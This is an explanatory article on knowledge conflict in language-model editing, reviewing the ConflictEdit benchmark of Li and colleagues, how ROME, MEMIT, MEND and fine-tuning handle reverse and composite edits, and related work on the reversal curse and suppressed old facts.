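# Knowledge conflict in language model editing: the finding of Zhoubo Li and colleagues

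## Knowledge editing and the ConflictEdit test

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when two edits to a model logically conflict. In many cases, the fact from the first edit survived the second, so both facts remained in the model. They called this knowledge conflict. Zhoubo Li and four of the five co-authors worked at Zhejiang University, and the fifth worked at Tencent. They presented the work as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

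Suppose someone edits a model so that Marie's husband is Jacques instead of Pierre, and then edits it again so that Jacques's wife is Maurice instead of Marie. The second edit should undo the first. Yet when a user asks whose husband Jacques is, the model may still answer "Marie". (The paper's other finding, knowledge distortion, concerns damage to further correct answers that an edit was never meant to touch.)

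A language model learns from text up to some date, so some of what it learns becomes outdated. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, gave the example of a model from 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Training a new model to fix one name is far too expensive, so researchers use editors, which are methods that make the correction directly.

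### What an edit is, and what the usual tests measure

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie, husband, Pierre). An edit replaces the object and leaves the other two parts alone:

e = (s, r, o → o*)

A language model's weights give every possible next word a probability. Because the model has no table in which to overwrite o, an edit shows up as a shift of probability from one object to another.

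Researchers test editors mainly on three measures, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) define in *Editing Large Language Models*, a comparison of editors that Zhoubo Li co-wrote. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object in response to the edited prompt. Generalization is the same accuracy on rephrasings of that prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's answer does not change.

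An editor can score well on reliability and generalization and still be useless. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on single facts from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false statements. Reliability was 99.90% and generalization was 97.53%, but locality was only 1.02%, meaning the edit changed the answer to almost every unrelated prompt. ROME, an editor that makes one targeted change to a single layer, reached 99.80% reliability and kept locality at 93.61%. Results like these made editing one fact look nearly solved.

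None of the three measures involves a second edit. Yao and colleagues describe the default procedure as editing one fact, evaluating the model, and rolling the edit back before going on to the next. The model never contains two edits at the same time, so they cannot conflict.

Some researchers leave the edits in place and make many in a row, and these sequential tests have revealed serious problems. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had degraded by 100. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) later reported sequential success rates close to zero for several weight-changing editors. These tests measure whether an earlier edit survives later edits to other facts, as it should. Li and colleagues instead tested whether an earlier edit goes away when a later one contradicts it.

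Locality scores are not much help with that question either, and may even be misleading. Common locality tests sample facts about other subjects and count any change in them as an error, but in a logical clash, some fact about another subject has to change. In the example above, the subject of the second edit is Jacques, but the subject of the fact that must disappear, (Marie, husband, Jacques), is Marie.

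Yao and colleagues had already tested one kind of logical consequence. They made a single edit to GPT-J and then asked the question in reverse, with the new object as the subject. GPT-J answered 46.42% of these reversed questions correctly after an edit with ROME, 47.67% with MEMIT (a relative of ROME), and none with MEND, a third editor. The test measures whether an edit spreads to what it implies, but not what happens to an earlier edit that conflicts with the new one.

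### The four editors

Li and colleagues tested four editors, all of which change the model's weights.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact until the probability of the new object is high enough. Li and colleagues confined it to one set of weights in one layer (layer 1 in GPT2-XL, layer 21 in GPT-J) and did not limit how much those weights could change.

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the same training signal but uses small auxiliary networks to turn it into a narrower update. These networks must first be trained on a collection of sample edits.

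ROME grew out of research into where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject's name in the input, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the correct answer. Apart from the states just before the output, those that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME rewrites one of these layers so that the name leads to the new object.

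MEMIT spreads the same kind of change over several layers, six in GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues built it to write thousands of facts at once (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022).

The MEMIT paper also gives a little evidence of how researchers then thought about contradictions. Its definition of a list of edits excludes entries that have the same subject and relation but different objects. A list that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player cannot also make him a footballer. The definition excludes only this direct kind of contradiction, so a list can still contain the conflicting edits (Marie, husband, Jacques) and (Jacques, wife, Maurice), because their subjects differ.

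Li and colleagues left out every editor that keeps the original weights unchanged. For example, SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and sends matching questions to a second model, and IKE puts the edited fact into the prompt. The finding of knowledge conflict therefore strictly applies only to editors that rewrite weights. The omission matters because Yao and colleagues had found that SERAC and T-Patcher, which adds a new neuron for each correction, stayed generally stable over long sequences of edits.

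ROME and MEMIT both rest on the hypothesis that modules in the middle layers store facts about a subject in an editable form. That hypothesis does not explain whether or how the weights connect a fact to its logical consequences. Li and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their ICLR slides, writing that "we do NOT fully understand knowledge structure in LLMs". Li's co-author Yunzhi Yao later led a progress report with Chen and colleagues, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing Charting the Next Steps*, which still described the field as "in its infancy".

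### Building ConflictEdit

ConflictEdit is a collection of edit pairs in which the second edit logically contradicts the first. A reverse edit changes one fact from opposite ends, as with Marie and Jacques. A composite edit changes facts about two different subjects, which conflict only through a logical rule and a third, unedited fact, called the tied fact. In both kinds, the new fact implied by the second edit should replace the old fact left by the first.

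One composite case in the paper uses the rule that if a person's mother has a spouse, that spouse is the person's father. Philip Leakey's parents were Mary Leakey and her husband Louis. The first edit makes Mary Campbell of Mamore the spouse of Mary Leakey. The second changes Philip's father from Mary Campbell of Mamore to Andres Ehin. The tied fact is that Philip's mother is Mary Leakey. The old fact is that Mary Leakey's spouse is Mary Campbell of Mamore, and the new fact is that her spouse is Andres Ehin. The case reads oddly because Li and colleagues sampled the replacement names from entities that fit the relation, without regard to plausibility.

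Li and colleagues selected their rules by hand, following a method from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Ho's team needed questions that take two steps of reasoning to answer. They started from the output of AMIE, a program that searches a knowledge graph (a database of triples) for regularities, and checked the candidate rules by hand to get 28 that suited Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph.

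For each rule, Li and colleagues collected from Wikidata an average of about 50,000 combinations of facts that fit it. They discarded combinations that had numerical descriptions or included the same entity twice. For composite edits, they also prompted the model with the tied fact and kept the case only if the model's most probable continuation contained the right object. Without this check, the model could fail to make an inference because it didn't know the tied fact in the first place.

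The final set has 2,500 cases of each kind, except for composite edits for GPT2-XL, where Li and colleagues kept 2,000 because that model did worse on the tied facts. They wrote a prompt for each relation, had GPT-4 produce 20 paraphrases, and picked the best 10 by hand. Each result is an average over the edited prompt and its related prompts, so an editing method gains little from fixing one exact wording.

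The rules are less strict than the word "logic" suggests. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that several of them fail in some cases, and they listed the mother-and-spouse rule with the conclusion "father/stepfather". The test also expects the model to apply this rule in reverse, reasoning from Philip's father to Mary's spouse. Given the rule, and given that Philip has only one father, it follows that Mary Campbell of Mamore is no longer Mary's spouse, but not that Andres Ehin is. Requiring the old fact to disappear is therefore better justified than requiring the new fact to take its place, at least for composite edits of this type.

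### The scores

Three scores measure the outcome. Let p₁ be a probability after the first edit and p₂ the same probability after the second.

Conflict score = share of cases in which p₂(new fact) > p₂(old fact)

Conflict magnitude = [p₁(old fact) − p₂(old fact)] / p₁(old fact)

Tied fact damage = [p₁(tied fact) − p₂(tied fact)] / p₁(tied fact)

Higher values are better for the first two and worse for the third. The paper reports all of them multiplied by 100. The probability of a fact here is the probability that the model produces its object, given a prompt with the subject and relation. For the conflict score, Li and colleagues word the new fact in either an explicit or an implicit mode, and the choice matters most for reverse edits.

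An invented case shows how the scores can part ways. Ben's mother is Clara. The first edit changes Clara's husband from David to Edgar, and the second changes Ben's father from Edgar to Frank. The test now expects Clara's husband to be Frank. Say the model gives these probabilities:

| Fact | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Old: Clara's husband is Edgar | 0.60 | 0.15 |
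| New: Clara's husband is Frank | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Tied: Ben's mother is Clara | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Frank, at 0.10, still scores below Edgar, at 0.15, so the case adds nothing to the conflict score. The conflict magnitude is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75, which looks like a success. The tied fact damage is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.60, so the second edit also removed more than half of the model's support for a fact it was not meant to change.

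Neither of the first two scores is sufficient alone. The conflict score compares only two candidates, so a model could pass while giving most of its probability to a third name. The magnitude is a proportion, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 scores the same as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40. It is negative if the second edit makes the old fact more likely.

### The control conditions

Li and colleagues ran two controls because a failure can be attributed to logic only if the editor can replace its own earlier edit. In the single-edit control, they changed a fact once, directly to its final object. In the coverage edit, they changed it twice with the same subject and relation, first (s, r, o₁ → o₂) and then (s, r, o₂ → o₃). These two edits contradict each other directly, so the model needs no inference to resolve the conflict.

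| Model and editor | Single-edit success | Coverage: conflict score | Coverage: conflict magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuning | 82.56 | 78.88 | 70.86 |
| GPT2-XL, MEND | 98.40 | 91.04 | 60.01 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 99.96 | 99.76 | 96.92 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 79.24 | 83.88 | 32.29 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.90 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 100.0 | 95.88 | 82.41 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0 | 99.80 | 94.25 |
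| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.64 | 88.91 |

On GPT-J, all four editors scored between 95.88 and 100 on the coverage edits, which served as controls, and the old fact lost at least four fifths of its probability. If one of these editors fails on a reverse or composite edit to GPT-J, a general inability to overwrite facts is unlikely to explain the failure.

On GPT2-XL, MEMIT's magnitude was only 32.29, so on average the old fact kept about two thirds of its probability even when the second edit named exactly the same subject and relation. MEMIT also failed roughly a fifth of the single-edit tests, even though an edit counts as a success if it raises the target's probability at all. When an old fact survives a logical clash under MEMIT on this model, the cause may simply be a weak edit. Fine-tuning also did worse on GPT2-XL, which Li and colleagues attribute to its poor transfer to rephrased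 prompts. ROME is the clearest case because it replaced its own earlier edits almost perfectly on both models.

Any lead that MEND holds over ROME or MEMIT on the logical clashes is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues trained MEND's auxiliary networks on ConflictEdit itself, "for convenience". The other three editors had no such preparation. Mitchell and colleagues intended editors to be tested on edits held out from training, but the ConflictEdit paper describes no such split, so some test pairs may have been among MEND's training examples. Even if none were, MEND had practice on the same relations. The advantage did not show in the GPT-J controls, where MEND had the lowest coverage scores of the four.

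The models were small and old even at the time. GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, came out in 2021. Larger models could be edited too, as Yao and colleagues had run ROME on two of them earlier in 2023. They found that an editor can work well on one model and poorly on another. On a standard question set, ROME's reliability was 99.34% with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX but 22.23% with OPT-13B. The score for OPT-13B was low because ROME has to invert a matrix that has no inverse in that model. Editing researchers have been slow to move on from the older models. *CounterMoral* (2026), on editing moral judgements, still used GPT2-XL for its main experiments and added only a smaller trial of ROME on Llama-2-7b.

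## Reverse edits: one fact changed from both ends

Written as triples, the two edits in the Marie and Jacques example are:

Edit 1: (Marie, husband, Pierre → Jacques)

Edit 2: (Jacques, wife, Marie → Maurice)

"Husband" and "wife" are reverse relations, so edit 2 also changes facts about two people besides Jacques. The old fact (Marie, husband, Jacques) no longer holds, and the new fact is (Maurice, husband, Jacques).

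The conflict score of Li and colleagues compares one probability for each fact. The two modes differ only in how they word the new one:

| Mode | New fact | Old fact |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Maurice" as the answer to "Jacques's wife is" | "Jacques" as the answer to "Marie's husband is" |
| Implicit | "Jacques" as the answer to "Maurice's husband is" | "Jacques" as the answer to "Marie's husband is" |

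Li and colleagues introduce the problem with the prompt "Jacques is the husband of", where the model must choose between Marie and Maurice. But as the paper's appendix defines the two modes, neither presents that choice in a single prompt.

In the coverage control, the old and new objects are answers to the same prompt, so a strong second edit leaves little probability for the old object. In a reverse edit, the two probabilities come from different prompts, and both can be close to 1. The second edit can therefore succeed completely without lowering the old fact's probability, unless something in the model connects the two facts.

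### The results in both modes

| Editor | GPT-J: explicit score | GPT-J: implicit score | GPT-J: magnitude | GPT2-XL: implicit score | GPT2-XL: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.60 | 4.16 | 97.20 | 15.20 | 71.11 |
| MEND | 88.92 | 6.40 | 60.72 | 15.32 | 60.50 |
| ROME | 56.84 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| MEMIT | 55.16 | 0.00 | −1.18 | 2.08 | −1.60 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the old fact kept essentially all of its probability on both models, and in most of these conditions it gained a little. Fine-tuning and MEND removed most of that probability, but the models still almost never ranked the inferred fact above the old one.

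The October 2023 version of the paper had a single conflict score, and its values for reverse edits match those in the implicit columns; the explicit score was added later. Li and colleagues' description of "a total failure" of ROME and MEMIT applies only to the implicit mode, since both editors pass more than half of the GPT-J cases in explicit mode.

That is a weak defence, though, because if both edits succeed, the explicit mode compares two high probabilities, and which is higher is close to random. Scores of 56.84 and 55.16 are about what one would expect from an editor that wrote both facts without connecting them. By contrast, a model can lose the old fact and still fail on the implicit score, because it must also infer the new one, as fine-tuning on GPT-J shows. The magnitude is the most direct measure of whether the old fact survives, and by that measure ROME and MEMIT did fail.

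The paper's commentary also seems to contain a slip. It says MEND and MEMIT retain the old knowledge, but the table indicates that ROME and MEMIT do. An earlier sentence in the same paragraph agrees with the table, stating that fine-tuning and MEND make the old knowledge vanish.

### Why an edit to Jacques leaves Marie alone

ROME treats one weight matrix, W, in a middle layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the pattern of activity that a subject's name produces in that layer, and its value is what the layer passes on about the subject. Meng and colleagues write a fact into W in three steps.

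First they compute a key kₑ for the subject by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the activity at the name's last token. This step doesn't use the relation, so "Jacques" has the same key whether the edit concerns his wife or his birthplace.

Next they search for a value vₑ that would make the model answer the edited prompt with the new object if the layer produced it at the subject's last token. A penalty term keeps the model's completions of "Jacques is a" close to what they were before, so that the edit changes only one property of the subject.

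Finally they change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Using it limits the disturbance to other entries in the memory. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also sets out. A rank-one change can move the layer's output along a single direction only, and by an amount that depends on the key that comes in. For any other key k, the output becomes:

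Ŵk = Wk + (vₑ − Wkₑ) × overlap, where overlap = (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk / (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ

The edited subject's key k equals kₑ, so the overlap is 1 and the output is exactly vₑ. The output hardly changes for a subject whose key has almost nothing in common with kₑ, because the overlap is close to 0.

Now apply this to the two edits:

1. Edit 1 writes "husband: Jacques" under Marie's key.
2. Edit 2 writes "wife: Maurice" under Jacques's key. If the overlap between the two keys is 0.01, Marie's entry moves by one hundredth of the change made to Jacques's.
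3. The prompt "Marie's husband is" contains Marie's name and not Jacques's. It retrieves Marie's entry, and the model answers "Jacques".
4. The prompt "Maurice's husband is" retrieves Maurice's entry, which neither edit touched. "Jacques" is about as unlikely an answer as it was before any editing.

The implicit score compares the probability in step 4 with the one in step 3, so a score of zero follows almost directly from how ROME works. MEMIT also keys its changes to the subject, and spreading them over several layers does not add a link between Jacques and Marie.

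On this account, ROME should do rather well on the question that introduces the problem, because "Jacques is the husband of" contains Jacques's name and is close to a paraphrase of the prompt in edit 2. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the original on 99.1% of paraphrases. The model would then contradict itself, naming Maurice when asked about Jacques but Jacques when asked about Marie.

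Meng and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that ROME edits associations in only one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### What the gradient-based editors did instead

Fine-tuning and MEND start from the gradient instead of writing to a subject's key. The gradient indicates how each weight should change to make "Maurice" a more likely answer to the prompt about Jacques's wife. Li and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is therefore better at detecting the reverse update.

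On GPT2-XL, fine-tuning reduced the old fact's probability by 71.11% when edit 2 named a different subject, and by 70.86% in the coverage control, where edit 2 named the same one. For MEND, the reductions were 60.50% and 60.01%. An update that captured the link between Jacques and Marie could produce this pattern, but so could an update that depends little on the subject. If the model begins to answer "Maurice" to all sorts of questions about spouses, "Marie's husband is Jacques" will become less probable, along with many facts that should have stayed.

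Fine-tuning's poor locality favours that second explanation. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-J on subjects similar to the edited one, for which the original object was still the right answer. The model gave the original object a higher probability than the new one on only 10.3% of prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 78.9% after ROME. The low implicit scores also fit this explanation, because a model that had worked out who was married to whom should have named a husband for Maurice.

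### The reversal curse

Li and colleagues suggest that the failure of ROME and MEMIT may stem from a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues had described weeks earlier in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model that learns "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* tested this with invented celebrities, so that the facts could not already be in the model's training data. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), some training sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first. After training on one order, the model was no more likely to produce the right answer than random words when tested in the other order.

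The reversal curse explains half of the reverse result. To pass in implicit mode, a model must infer "Maurice's husband is Jacques" from "Jacques's wife is Maurice", and models fail to make that step. But *The Reversal Curse* is about facts that a model fails to learn, so it doesn't explain knowledge conflict, in which a model keeps a fact that an edit should have replaced.

Another test covers both. Xu, Ma and colleagues first released it in October 2023 in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, which they have since revised and renamed *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. They make a single edit and then question the model in the reverse direction. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. Asked for the capital of England, the model should now answer "Paris" and no longer "London". They kept only cases in which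 the unedited model gave the original answer, so the new fact always conflicts with one the model had already learned. This has the structure of a reverse edit, except that the old fact comes from the model's original training and not from an earlier edit.

The revised version includes newer models. These are the results for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, in per cent. AlphaEdit is a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT:

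| Editor | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41 | 0.26 | 9.37 |
| MEND | 84.36 | 0.52 | 7.33 |
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| MEMIT | 97.72 | 0.19 | 28.88 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |

In one case, an edit with ROME made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". The model completed the edited sentence correctly, but when asked who wrote "Tainted Love", it gave the original answer, Ed Cobb. The better results on yes-or-no questions fit the subject-key explanation, because a question like "Is Paris the capital of England?" contains the edited subject's name and can retrieve what the editor stored under it.

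These reverse scores are far below the 46.42% that Yao and colleagues measured for ROME on GPT-J. The newer test is harder because it requires the model to already have a competing answer, and this may explain part of the gap.

Xu and colleagues also found that the probability of the original answer to the reversed question stayed almost unchanged under every editor they tried. For ROME and MEMIT, this extends Li and colleagues' result to a larger and more recent model. The result differs for fine-tuning and MEND, which had removed most of the old fact in ConflictEdit. The difference could be due to Li and colleagues' unconstrained fine-tuning and MEND's training on ConflictEdit. A fact learned in training may also be harder to remove than one an editor has just written. The apparent advantage of gradient-based editors on reverse edits therefore doesn't seem to be general.

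### Curing the curse, and whether that would help

To reduce the reversal curse, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar units kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation. Whether such a model would resolve a reverse edit depends on how it stores the fact. If it stores a marriage once and derives both "Marie's husband" and "Jacques's wife" from it, changing either should change both, but if it stores the two separately, an editor can still change one and miss the other.

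Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that the first kind of storage is possible. They generated 1,000 families of ten people each and trained small models from scratch on facts such as who is whose husband or son. For half the families, they left out every fact about fathers and mothers, which the models then had to infer. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Models trained with little weight decay, which discourages large weights, failed on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models answered almost all of the missing facts correctly, but others with the same setting still failed.

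In a successful model, the researchers could represent each relation r as a matrix Mᵣ and score a pair of people as sᵀMᵣo, where s and o are the model's internal representations of the subject and object. Swapping the two people corresponds to transposing the matrix, so the matrix for "husband" also gives the one for "wife". In the middle layers, this method picked the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with one third by chance. When Kim and colleagues edited a fact in a model with this structure, the reverse fact and others that depended on it also changed. These related facts did not change in models without the structure, even when the edit itself succeeded.

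Whether an old fact survives an edit therefore depends on the model as well as the editor, since the same edit can spread in one model and stay isolated in another. But these models had about 206 million parameters and were trained only on eight perfectly regular family relations, so the result may not hold for models trained on ordinary text.

The evidence from other training methods is less encouraging. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared methods that hide parts of a text and train the model to restore them. These methods improved reversal only when the training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The researchers found little sign that the models used one representation for both directions, and the forward and reverse facts seemed to be stored separately. If that is right, a model can answer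 reversed questions well and still be prone to knowledge conflict.

Bidirectional editors treat the two directions of a fact as separate entries and try to write both. The original version of Xu and colleagues' work included one such editor, BIRD, which added training objectives for both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text and so can learn to predict either end of a fact. Even in these models, an update fitted to one key may not change the answer to the reverse question. The paper proposes Multi-View Edit, which installs keys from both sides of the statement.

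Writing both sides of edit 2 would record Jacques as Maurice's husband, so that fact would no longer depend on inference. It might not remove the record of Jacques as Marie's husband, because the statement "Jacques's wife is Maurice" does not contain Marie's name, so neither of its two keys is hers. An editor would also have to recognise that the earlier edit is now false and withdraw it.

### Old facts behind successful edits

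In the cases so far, the second edit did not reach the fact that survived. Later research has found that an old fact can also survive under the subject and relation that an editor changed.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. But when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model goes back to "Joe Biden". They tried three kinds of text before the prompt: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary about the old answer.

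On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME and MEMIT both succeeded on every plain prompt. With the Wikipedia summary placed before the prompt, the model returned to its original answer in 54.95% of cases after ROME, 52.75% after MEMIT and 72.53% after AlphaEdit. The question alone had this effect in 38.37%, 37.21% and 34.52% of cases. These rates probably overstate the problem for edits in general, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases that fit their definition of superficial editing. All three openings also concern the old answer, which gives the model a cue that an ordinary question would not. Still, their analysis of the model's internal states suggests more than simple confusion. Certain attention heads in the later layers, which move information between positions in the text, brought the original answer back just before the model produced its output.

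Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old facts without changing the prompt. They used a trained mask that sets a small share of the weights in an edited layer to zero. If ROME had overwritten a fact, removing some of the edited weights should not bring it back. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations, using GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5.

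Before masking, the edited models preferred the original object to the edited one in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, they preferred it in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the model and editor. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. This preference is a fairly weak test, but the model's top answer also matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, 35 times the normal level for ROME on GPT-2 XL, and later layers attend to it at the expense of the original fact. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME evidently depends on the weights the mask removes.

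Their experiments concern facts from original training, not facts written by an earlier edit. In the Marie example, they suggest that Pierre may still be in the weights too. After two ROME edits, the model would have Jacques as Marie's husband, Maurice as Jacques's wife, and Pierre still stored but suppressed by the first edit.

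## Composite edits: a clash that runs through a third fact

The edits about Marie and Jacques concern one marriage. In a composite edit, the clash runs through the tied fact. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare:

Edit 1: (Hamlet, written in, English → French)

Edit 2: (Shakespeare, language, French → German)

Tied fact: (Shakespeare, notable work, Hamlet)

The rule is that a writer writes in the language of his or her notable work. If Shakespeare now writes in German and Hamlet is his work, then Hamlet should be in German too, which contradicts the edit that makes it French. Without the tied fact that Hamlet is Shakespeare's work, the two edits would not clash, since a play can be in French while an unrelated author writes in German.

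The Leakey case from the dataset has the same structure:

| | Hamlet | Leakey family |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Notable work and its language give the author's language | Mother and her spouse give the father |
| Subject of edit 1 | Hamlet | Mary Leakey |
| Subject of edit 2 | Shakespeare | Philip Leakey |
| Tied fact | Shakespeare's notable work is Hamlet | Philip's mother is Mary Leakey |
| Old fact | Hamlet's language is French | Mary's spouse is Mary Campbell of Mamore |
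| New fact | Hamlet's language is German | Mary's spouse is Andres Ehin |

In both examples, the tied fact and edit 2 have the same subject. This matters for ROME and MEMIT, which store each edit under its subject's name. (The paper's general formula puts the subject of edit 1 first in the tied fact, which fits neither example.)

Edit 2 is also written as if edit 1 had already spread, because it changes Shakespeare's language from French rather than English. If an editor stored edit 1 only under Hamlet, the model would still give Shakespeare's language as English. This does not hinder edit 2, since the editors target the new object regardless of the old one, but the chain may have been broken before the second edit.

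### The results

In explicit mode, the conflict score compares the probability of "German" as Shakespeare's language with that of "French" as Hamlet's. These probabilities again come from two prompts, so both can be high. In implicit mode, "German" and "French" are alternative answers to a single prompt about Hamlet, so they cannot both have a probability above one half. This makes the implicit score a cleaner test here than it was for reverse edits.

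| Model and editor | Explicit score | Implicit score | Magnitude | Tied fact damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuning | 75.45 | 57.65 | 64.28 | 88.75 |
| GPT2-XL, MEND | 84.85 | 81.35 | 43.45 | 72.09 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 71.70 | 38.70 | 37.04 | 69.55 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 57.15 | 29.40 | −1.50 | 24.63 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 96.68 | 88.92 | 88.98 | 89.97 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 83.04 | 73.52 | 63.99 | 42.95 |
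| GPT-J, ROME | 77.60 | 29.24 | 39.27 | 81.02 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 75.48 | 49.28 | 28.78 | 64.51 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and MEND show "superior performance" on composite edits. They think ROME and MEMIT write the edits well but leave the edited facts disconnected from everything else. They also note that most of the editors badly damage the tied fact. The damage is mildest with MEMIT on GPT2-XL, but the old fact didn't lose any probability there, and MEMIT's edits to that model were weak even in the controls.

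ROME and MEMIT still did better here than on reverse edits, where their implicit scores on GPT-J were zero. Shared surnames may be part of the reason. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, and "Mary Leakey" and "Philip Leakey" end in the same token, so a change stored under Philip may also affect Mary's entry. In a reverse edit, the subject of edit 2 is a replacement name sampled for edit 1, so it would share a surname with the other person only by chance. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not apply to the Hamlet and Shakespeare example.

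### Inference or forgetting

Fine-tuning on GPT-J scores best in the first three columns and worst in the last. After edit 2, the tied fact had lost about 90% of its probability, so the link that made the edits clash was largely gone. A model that no longer connects Shakespeare with Hamlet has little basis for inferring Hamlet's language from Shakespeare's. The high scores may therefore reflect broad forgetting and a general tendency to answer "German". This is an inference from the table that Li and colleagues do not draw.

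The reverse edits support this. On GPT-J, fine-tuning's implicit score rose from 4.16 on reverse edits to 88.92 on composite edits, and MEND's rose from 6.40 to 73.52. In a reverse edit, edit 2 trains the model to produce "Maurice", but the implicit answer is "Jacques". In a composite edit, edit 2 trains the model to produce "German", which is also the implicit answer. If that word spills over into questions about other subjects, it doesn't lower the editor's implicit score, and it looks like inference.

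Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured this kind of spillover after single edits. In their example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They then ask who founded Amazon (another subject, same relation) and when Microsoft was founded (same subject, another relation). These are average probabilities on GPT-J, in per cent, beside the tied fact damage from ConflictEdit:

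| Editor | Edited answer given for another subject | Correct answer to another question about the same subject | Tied fact damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 6.95 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 56.46 | 0.38 | 89.97 |
| MEND | 13.33 | 6.80 | 42.95 |
| ROME | 2.51 | 1.80 | 81.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.95 | 2.90 | 64.51 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-J assigned the edited answer more than half of its probability even when the question was about a different subject. The two editors with the highest implicit scores on composite edits are also the two whose edits most affect answers about other subjects. The match isn't exact, because in the Leakey case the new name would have to carry over from a question about a father to one about a spouse, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure effects that far from the edit.

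The other columns may explain why ROME damages the tied fact so much with so little spillover. Edit 2 rewrites what the model retrieves for "Shakespeare", and recalling his notable work depends on that same entry. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ROME cut the probability of correct answers to other questions about the edited subject by about three quarters, and MEMIT cut it by more than half. The four editors rank in the same order on this measure as on tied fact damage. The orders differ on GPT2-XL, where fine-tuning lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 4.90 to 4.20, yet tied fact damage was 88.75. Single-edit spillover therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

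The gradient-based editors could still have made a real inference despite damaging the tied fact. The tied fact might have helped direct the update before the update damaged it, and a fact that loses 90% of its probability can still be the model's top answer if every alternative is weaker. MEND on GPT-J is the best candidate for real inference, with an implicit score of 73.52 and the lowest tied-fact damage of the four. But Li and colleagues trained MEND on ConflictEdit, so it may have learned which answers to change without the model using the link.

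A matched control would settle this. It would change the language of a play by someone other than Shakespeare to French, then make Shakespeare write in German. No rule connects these two edits, so the play should stay in French. If fine-tuned GPT-J preferred "German" for 85% of these unlinked plays, inference could account for only about four points of its score of 88.92. If it preferred "German" for almost none of them, Li and colleagues' reading would hold. It would also help to report the implicit score separately for cases where the tied fact remained the model's top answer.

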